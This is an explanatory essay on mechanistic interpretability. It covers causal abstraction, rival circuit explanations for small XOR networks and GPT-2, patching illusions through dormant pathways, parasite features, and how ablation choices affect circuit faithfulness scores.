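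Sutter and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. Their main experiment tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in those sentences could also appear in the training sentences. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the randomly initialised model with 410 million parameters. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The random model's earlier score apparently depended on what the map had learned about particular names.

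Once a particular map is fixed, it predicts the result of every new swap, and the network may not behave as predicted. Kitcher's relation cannot fail in this way because it holds by definition. People choose which map to propose but have no control over how well it then performs on new names.

A failed search is harder to interpret. In one run with the smallest random model, the training error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who had stopped at 5,000 steps might have concluded that no suitable map could be learned. Sutter and colleagues also tried five other versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start. For one, they found no good map even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

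Even a perfect search for maps would not settle what makes an account correct. The theorem applies to all inputs, including untested ones, so if its assumptions hold for a trained model, every algorithm for the task has a map that works for every name. If "the network runs this algorithm" means only that a perfect map exists, all these algorithms are correct, however hard their maps are to find. The failed searches count against an algorithm's correctness only if a correct account must also have a map that people can learn from some inputs and use on others, which the definition of causal abstraction does not require.

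## Rival accounts that fit the same network equally well

If the alignment map is unrestricted, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes causal abstraction a trivial standard for algorithms with the right outputs, because they all pass. A standard can also reject most candidates and still accept several that contradict one another. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the evidence does not identify a single answer. It is a less serious failure than triviality, since the standard still rules out many accounts. But strict limits on the map do not always prevent it. Méloux and colleagues looked for non-identifiability in networks so small that they could list the candidate accounts and check each one.

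### Counting the accounts of a tiny network

In one study, researchers trained small networks to compute logic gates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An account of this network lists the simpler gates it computes on the way to the answer and the neurons that hold each gate's result.

Researchers look for such accounts in two ways. Some find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no errors. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate by setting a boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. An interpretation is consistent if the neuron's value always matches what the gate would output given the values of the neurons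 that feed it.

Other researchers start with the "what" by proposing an algorithm, then search the network for neurons that could carry its variables. They test each candidate mapping by swapping activations. Méloux and colleagues call a mapping perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1, and they count only minimal mappings to avoid counting variants of the same mapping separately.

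For one XOR network, the first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 accounts in total. The second strategy, tried with only two algorithms, produced 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

Accounts of the same network at different levels of detail can all be right. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two accounts incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

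As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and the circuit figures are underestimates because the search covered only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

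Méloux and colleagues found that fewer accounts fit a network when they trained it to compute more gates at once, up to four. Beyond four, the number of accounts did not clearly change. The drop is consistent with their expectation that a network trained on more gates would have less spare capacity.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and one output. The narrow final part contained 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier part contains even one working circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network has at least that many. The problem therefore persists with more realistic data, although the part they could search was hardly bigger than a logic-gate network.

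The two strategies yield very different numbers of accounts. In the basic version of the experiment, the average network had about 107,000 circuit readings but only about 10 perfect minimal mappings, covering an average of 2.7 algorithms. The searches consider different candidates, so the gap does not measure how many accounts the swaps eliminate. But the larger number comes from a test that never swaps internal values, and some of the conflicts it leaves are easy to settle.

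### Two copies of one mechanism

Some accounts seem to compete because a network computes the same thing twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

On one account the circuit is A alone, on another it is B alone, and on a third it is both. If we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0, all three accounts pass, since either unit alone can reproduce the output. The table shows what happens if we set one unit by hand and run the whole network.

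| Input | Intervention | Network's output | Predicted by "A alone" | Predicted by "B alone" | Predicted by "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the account with both units is entirely right. The other two are partly right, because A and B are each sufficient for the behaviour. Each is wrong only about the other unit, which does play a role. Two researchers who had each found one of the circuits would have no reason to argue about who was right, and could combine their results.

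Two parallel mechanisms can also use different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a network that runs two circuits side by side and averages their outputs. The paper proves that each circuit is a valid abstraction of the whole network, but the proof allows interventions only on the input and the output. If we changed a value inside one circuit so that its output went from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.5. An account of either circuit alone would not predict this, but an account of both would.

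*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermination and recommends more varied interventions. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network a second pathway may operate only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### One pathway read in two ways

Other accounts can't both be true. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one sparse circuit in another XOR network. The circuit has four hidden neurons. Let p and q be the two in the first layer, and r and s the two in the second. On one reading:

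- p is 0 only if both inputs are 1.
- q is 1 only if both inputs are 0.
- r is 0 only if p is 1 and q is 0.
- s is 1 if p or q is 1.
- The output is "not r".

A second reading describes all four hidden neurons the same way but describes the output as "s and not r". Both readings give the right answer for every input, because r and s are never both 0. We can make them both 0 with a swap, by running the circuit on (1,1) and giving r the value it has on (0,1).

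| Run | p | q | r | s | Output if it is "not r" | Output if it is "s and not r" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) with r from (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit's output after the swap is either above the boundary between 0 and 1 or below it, so at least one reading is false. Combining the two readings doesn't help, although combining A and B did, because these two make opposite claims about the same neuron. Which one is wrong is a matter of fact that a single swap would settle. Both readings meet the standard for circuits only because the standard does not include that swap.

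A third reading, that s copies p and the output is again "not r", is harder to test. It differs from the first reading only when p is 0 and q is 1, which no input produces. We can produce this combination by running the circuit on (0,0) and giving p its value from (1,1), but on both readings r is then 1 and the output is 0. IIA compares only outputs, so it cannot distinguish these readings. We would have to look at the activation of s.

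Not all 24 readings conflict, even though Méloux and colleagues count them as different. The boundaries they report for p show that its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are. Half of the readings use a low boundary, so that p means "not both", and half use a high one, so that it means "neither". Both labels are true of the neuron, which in effect counts how many inputs are 1.

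The accounts that passed the swap test in this network also include duplicates. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged at the intermediate steps, so any swap has the same effect under either. The other two, which check twice whether at least one input is 1, are related in the same way. The four algorithms therefore reduce to two, and their twelve mappings to six. The averages for other networks may include similar pairs.

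The counts therefore overstate the number of rival hypotheses, but they show that the usual standards accept accounts that cannot all be true. A researcher who stopped after finding one reading of the circuit would have no sign that the reading might be wrong about the output neuron.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for several. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used. They penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each solved the task perfectly with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 connections, 4.1% of those in either. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections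 appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Earlier studies found backup mechanisms, which stay mostly idle until someone disables the main one. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ because all of them are active when the model runs normally.

However, the two circuits are not independent copies like A and B. If they were, GPT-2 should still solve the task without the first circuit, because nearly all of the second would remain. Instead, its accuracy falls to 46%, about what it would get by guessing. Either the few connections the two circuits share are essential, or the rest of the network outweighs the effect of what remains of the second circuit.

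Some evidence suggests that shared connections matter. Chen and colleagues found three connections that solve 86.7% of cases by themselves, and their circuits dropped to an average of 52.3% without them. But when they split the task by the order in which the names appear, they found, for each order, good circuits that used none of the three. The small overlap between circuits may therefore hide a common mechanism in some cases and reflect real alternatives in others.

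Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using sets of tokens that ranged from rare to common. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also worked.

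Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small models to use two separate rules, checked that each rule relied on different components, and found that the method detected the difference in both structure and function. So when Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two incompatible accounts, the accounts may differ only in which connections a search happened to keep. This does not hold in every case, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

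The number of rivals may also depend on how strongly a model favours its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that small language models answer in two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step only, which often made the model favour "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

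The whole group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results. It would make sense if many different small changes can alter the answer when the model is already close to switching. If so, finding two groups of neurons that both change the answer is weak evidence of two mechanisms.

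### When two interpretations are the same

To count rival accounts, we need to know when two of them are the same account in different words. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The formulas "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are equivalent because exchanging the labels turns a mapping for one into a mapping for the other. The readings "not r" and "s and not r" are not equivalent, because we could build a network that responds to the swap as the first predicts, and it would not implement the second.

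The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if we can choose any level, all networks with the same behaviour share an interpretation, since we can describe each as a single step from input to output. The definition also needs limits on the alignment map because of the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

Nobody can examine every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva developed a method, called Congruity, that works with samples. It compares two networks without requiring anyone to interpret either of them:

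1. Make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons with new variants.

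If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score close to 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count or compare its elements, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high congruity scores. Two different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting algorithm and a counting one scored 0.01. Congruity therefore seems to capture degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

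Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Other researchers had already concluded from the circuits that the two families solve the task differently. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they are not sure why.

In a third experiment, they compared how GPT-2 names parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, whose prediction they had expected to depend mainly on grammar. A score of 0.48 for such different tasks is hard to interpret, because both sets of activations come from the same model and may be similar for reasons that have little to do with a shared algorithm.

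Sun and Toneva hope that researchers can interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that is equivalent according to Congruity. This could save a lot of work, but it would not reduce the number of rival accounts. If two incompatible accounts fit the small model and nobody has ruled either out, both are also candidates for the large one.

### Accepting several accounts or tightening the standard

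One response to their results that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to give up the demand for a single explanation and accept any account that helps people predict or control the network. They cite van Fraassen and Achinstein for this view. They also point to a dispute over a method of finding variables in a network's activations. Critics objected that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered in part that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think that stating an explanation's goal resolves such disputes.

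They also compare rival accounts to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists use both without choosing between them. The comparison works for accounts that agree about the result of every intervention, as the relabelled formulas for XOR do, but not for "not r" and "s and not r", which predict different outputs for the same swap. Either formula will predict the circuit's answers to ordinary inputs, but only one will always give the right result for someone who wants to control the circuit by changing r. So even a standard based on usefulness can reject one of the two if the intended uses include that intervention.

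The second response is to tighten the standard, for example by preferring the sparsest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Sparsity also cannot separate the 24 readings of the XOR circuit, since they all use the same neurons.

In the network with two copies, sparsity rules out the correct account, which includes both units, and leaves the two that are only partly true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that simplicity could not then favour A over B, because exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged.

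Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a stricter use of causal abstraction. IIA lets an account ignore parts of the network, but they would require the account to cover every part or give a causal reason for any omission. This would exclude both "A alone" and "B alone", since each leaves out a unit that can change the output. They also suggest testing an account against several criteria at several levels of description, as neuroscientists do, instead of optimising a single score.

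They are not certain that any standard will leave just one account. Many of the searches needed to find and check explanations are computationally intractable for large networks, so some questions about mechanism may never be settled. That would limit what researchers can find out, but it would not make two contradictory claims about the same neuron both true.

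## What intervention tests can and cannot rule out

For a neural network, the natural limit on what counts as relevant in an explanation is causal faithfulness. An account is causally faithful if it describes the causes actually at work in the network, not merely ones that fit its behaviour. Under this limit, an explanation may cite only what makes a difference inside the network, which excludes information that the network holds but never uses. Researchers check for causal faithfulness by intervening on the network, and interventions refute many accounts that correlations would support. But an account can pass an intervention test and still misdescribe the network.

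### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about that property, but the network may not use that information.

In the first hidden layer of the equality network, for example, h1 is above zero only when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only when x2 is larger than x1. A probe could learn to tell, without error, which item of the first pair is larger. But the second hidden layer receives only the sum h1 + h2. Swapping the values of h1 and h2 makes the activations indicate that the other item is larger, but it never changes the output. The probe would support the claim that the network computes its output by determining which item is larger, but the intervention refutes that claim.

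Trained networks can also encode properties that their task does not require. In controlled tests with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe could extract such a property with high accuracy. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. Because removing anything might do damage, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control. They concluded that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with the property's importance to the task.

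A successful probe may not have found the intended property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but failed on negated statements, apparently because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. The paper considers failure more informative in one respect, because the failure of every attempted probe is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent.

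Interventions support only limited claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses some requests. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer. Replacing that layer's activations can show that the replacement changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, because an intervention can produce the right behaviour through computations the model does not normally use.

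### Patching through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a very small network in which this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and outputs x again:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3.

Unit h1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit h2 is dormant. It could affect the output, but no input moves it from 0. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

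Researchers often patch a single activation direction instead of a whole unit. They measure how far the base and source activations differ along that direction and move the base activation by that amount. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and the direction points equally along h1 and h2. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2. Patching along this direction adds 2 to each unit.

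| Run | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base with h1 from source | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with h2 from source | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with h3 from source | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base patched along the tilted direction | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching h1 or h2 alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the direction between them works as well as patching h3. The intervention takes the difference between the inputs from h1, which the network ignores, and puts part of it into h2, where it affects the output but would not otherwise appear. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that this direction stores x.

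Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary neurons, seemed to contribute very little.

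The researchers used distributed alignment search, which searches for a direction along which swapping activations produces the predicted output. They searched once in the MLP's activations and once in the residual stream, and measured how much swapping along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a reduction above 100% means it prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

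| What they patched | Reduction, MLP | Reduction, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Replacing all the MLP's activations even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. Every direction there can affect some later component, so the researchers used the part read by three heads known to copy the name. They concluded that the direction in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation and the one in the MLP is an illusion.

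They found a stronger version of the effect when a model recalls facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Patching a direction in an MLP could make the model name another city, even though replacing all the MLP's activations had a negligible effect. This may also explain why a well-known method of editing facts works even on layers that do not seem to store them. A successful edit is not evidence of where the model stores the fact.

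### Whether such a pathway makes an account wrong

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". A network's activations usually vary across inputs in some directions that later weights ignore, and nothing requires the network to avoid this. If a direction that carries a variable partly overlaps with the ignored ones, Wu and colleagues regard the overlap as a fact about the network's geometry.

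They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the small network, everyone agrees that h3 carries the signal. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the h3 direction affects the output. Patching with this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect, so the proposed test would classify h3 as an illusion too.

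That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the usual formula for patching requires, the output moves all the way to 5. But the tilted direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than h3 does. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot pick out the faithful direction in this network, though the 20% figure makes the problem look more general than it is. The network has only one output, whereas an MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768. With one output, the weights respond to only one direction, so every patch that works must have a component along it.

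Wu and colleagues' criticism of the language-model evidence is more damaging. The MLP patch reduced the model's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. A preference can fall by half without changing any answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Wu and colleagues treat 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that each direction in the facts experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for others, and that it matched only a trivial algorithm that returns the source input's answer.

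Makelov and colleagues defended their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, and three with effects this large would together change the answer. This is a good reason to study small effects, but it does not show that a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can mislead, because the IIA for the MLP was low.

The two sides also mean different things by a correct account. For Wu and colleagues, an algorithm with an IIA of 100% faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions they perform. Makelov and colleagues also want the account to describe a pathway that the network uses without intervention. They admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define, and they consider another interpretation of their result, in which the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel out. They think this is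 less likely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, and partly because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part in the task.

No intervention on the small network could show which description of its hidden layer is correct. We can describe the layer with three new coordinates, one of which is the tilted direction. In these coordinates, the tilted direction carries x to the output, and the other two are disconnected and dormant. The old and new descriptions predict the same output for every possible setting of the hidden values. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their labels for the three units are artificial. For language models, they rely on the assumption that attention heads and MLPs are natural units, because researchers have often found that they have different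 functions.

### A feature made from two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with linear maps related to the theorem on non-linear ones. Its thought experiment starts with an English-language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and adds one neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

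An absurd rule might give masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The model does not follow this rule, but a direction in its activations controls the number of the verb. An alignment map can use a direction halfway between that one and the gender neuron, at 45 degrees to each. The gender neuron differs by 2 between "man" and "woman", so patching from "woman" into "man" along the halfway direction adds 1 to the gender neuron and 1 along the number direction. If that is enough to make the verb plural, gender appears to control number, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

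The model normally uses the direction that controls number, unlike the dormant unit h2. The direction that records gender can also be connected to other parts of the model. In a real model, it might help choose between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusions as a special case.

A parasite feature involves a discriminative direction and a steering direction. A direction is discriminative for a feature if, for some positive threshold δ_disc, activations along it are above δ_disc for every input with the feature and below −δ_disc for every input without it. A direction steers a behaviour if, for some positive threshold δ_steer, the model shows the behaviour whenever the activation along the direction is above δ_steer and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below −δ_steer. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses differences along a discriminative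 direction to move activations along a steering direction that is causally independent of the discriminative direction.

They prove that an invertible linear map can do this if the two directions are not parallel and

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2·δ_disc).

Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold, ε_max is the largest size of any activation along the steering direction, and ε_spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

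The condition matters because the map multiplies each difference along the discriminative direction by an adjustable factor k to produce a shift along the steering direction. This shift must be large enough to change the output when base and source belong to different classes, but small enough to leave it unchanged when they belong to the same class. Suppose the difference is always at least 8 between classes and at most 1 within a class, and that a shift of 1.5 always changes the output while a shift below 0.5 never does. With k = 0.3, swaps between classes shift the activation by at least 2.4 and swaps within a class by at most 0.3, so both kinds of swap produce the outputs that the false account predicts.

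A rotation cannot stretch differences in this way, but Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The classes must already be far enough apart that δ_disc > ε_max + δ_steer, and inputs within a class must vary little along both directions.

### Agreement and addition

Their experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates a layer's activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. They first trained such maps to make gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1b, using 400 pairs of sentences and testing on another 50. The maps had strong effects in many layers and worked better than rotations alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map made the intended verb about 17 times more probable relative to the other, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT2-Medium, both kinds of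 map reached 12 to 13 times, so the extra flexibility may not always be necessary.

The absurd rule about verbs is easy to refute without intervening on the model. It predicts "are" after "the woman next to the counter", but the model favours "is". The intervention test missed this because, for two sentences with the same gender, it checked only that the swap changed nothing.

Their second task is harder to dismiss, because the algorithm gives the right answers and researchers had seriously proposed it. When adding two-digit numbers, a model might add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and record in a separate variable whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. If we copy the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations.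 Intervening on a direction found with the more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think the direction is a parasite:

- They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. When they trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
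- Removing both dimensions from the model hardly affected its addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.
- The carry could be made to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7.

The last result is the most informative. If a map can make the carry change the answer by 7, then the fact that a map can make it change the answer by 10 is little evidence that the model does this itself. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence from removal is weaker, because models can compensate for missing components. None of these results rules out a carry variable, since Llama might represent one non-linearly.

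They found a similar effect in reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". With one map, the subject of the review, food or entertainment, controlled whether Llama judged it positive or negative. Swapping between the two subjects made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other judgement.

They conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, even with linear maps or rotations. This goes further than the theorem on non-linear maps, because researchers had hoped simple maps would avoid the problem.

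However, the definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues do not formally define causal independence. They suggest it is usually enough that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and the number of a verb, or that moving along one does not affect the output boundary set by the other. The first condition relies on what we already know about English. This resembles the reply van Fraassen's defenders gave to Kitcher and Salmon, that accepted science determines what could be relevant. Relying on prior knowledge works for grammar, but we have no accepted theory of how a language model ought to add.

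### How researchers remove the rest of the network

Tests of circuits have a different weakness. Researchers usually disable everything outside the circuit and call the share of the behaviour that remains the circuit's faithfulness, but they have to replace the disabled activations with something. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the values from another input.

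Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six such choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to disable components or the connections between them, at which words to intervene, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies they compared each made a different combination of choices.

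The best-known circuit for indirect object identification originally recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100% or below 0% (a negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong name). The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole components. When Miller and colleagues instead disabled connections at the specified words, the median score was well over 100%. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging before taking the percentage. Scores varied widely between sentences, so a good average could hide many cases in which the circuit did not match the model.

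The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as well as how circuits score. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs rather than trained. One of these models calculates, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries information about position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another text, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods of finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three found the right circuit perfectly when the researchers judged them by the kind of ablation the methods used.

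Knowing the whole program therefore did not settle which circuit was correct. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

Later work has confirmed that the choice of ablation method matters, though not always. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. Disabling certain attention heads made it return to ordinary addition in every case, whichever of three kinds of ablation the researchers used. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used mean ablation to retest circuits that had worked with resample ablation. On a task about documenting Python code, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. The choice of method seemed to matter more when a larger share of connections was disabled.

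A high score may also have a cause other than the one the test is meant to detect. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one set of attention heads preserved much of a Llama model's accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the score may reflect redundancy, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that were interfering.

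No replacement value has become standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but acknowledges that it is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with a range of values from other inputs. In early results, even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to pass.

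Some researchers look for findings that hold across different kinds of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks attention heads by how likely they are to act as backups for others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of ablation, while disabling heads one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Other work, such as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), measures how its results change with the kind of ablation rather than assuming that one circuit is correct for all of them.

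### What the choice of test leaves to the audience

If the right circuit depends on the kind of ablation, and researchers choose the ablation to suit their interests, the audience seems to decide what is relevant. Miller and colleagues come close to saying this when they recommend zero ablation to someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation to someone who takes this for granted and wants to know how the model predicts which name.

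In van Fraassen's terms, these researchers have chosen different contrast classes. One asks why the model answered "Mary" rather than any other word, and the other asks why it answered "Mary" rather than "John". Their choice of contrast class is harmless because neither can choose the test result.

That defence covers only some of the choices. Asking why the model answered "Mary" doesn't settle whether to calculate percentages before averaging, or whether to average over ten sentences or a hundred, yet both choices change the score. A few choices do have a right answer. For example, a circuit described as a set of connections should be tested by disabling connections. Where there is no right answer, a researcher who tries several methods and reports the best score has influenced the result without asking a different question.

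Joshi and colleagues argue that what we can learn about a model always depends on the ways we can interact with it. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. But the filing was already magnetised before anyone used the magnet. Similarly, the conflict between "not r" and "s and not r" in the XOR circuit existed before anyone performed a swap, so an audience that never asks for the swap won't learn the answer, but doesn't change it by not asking.

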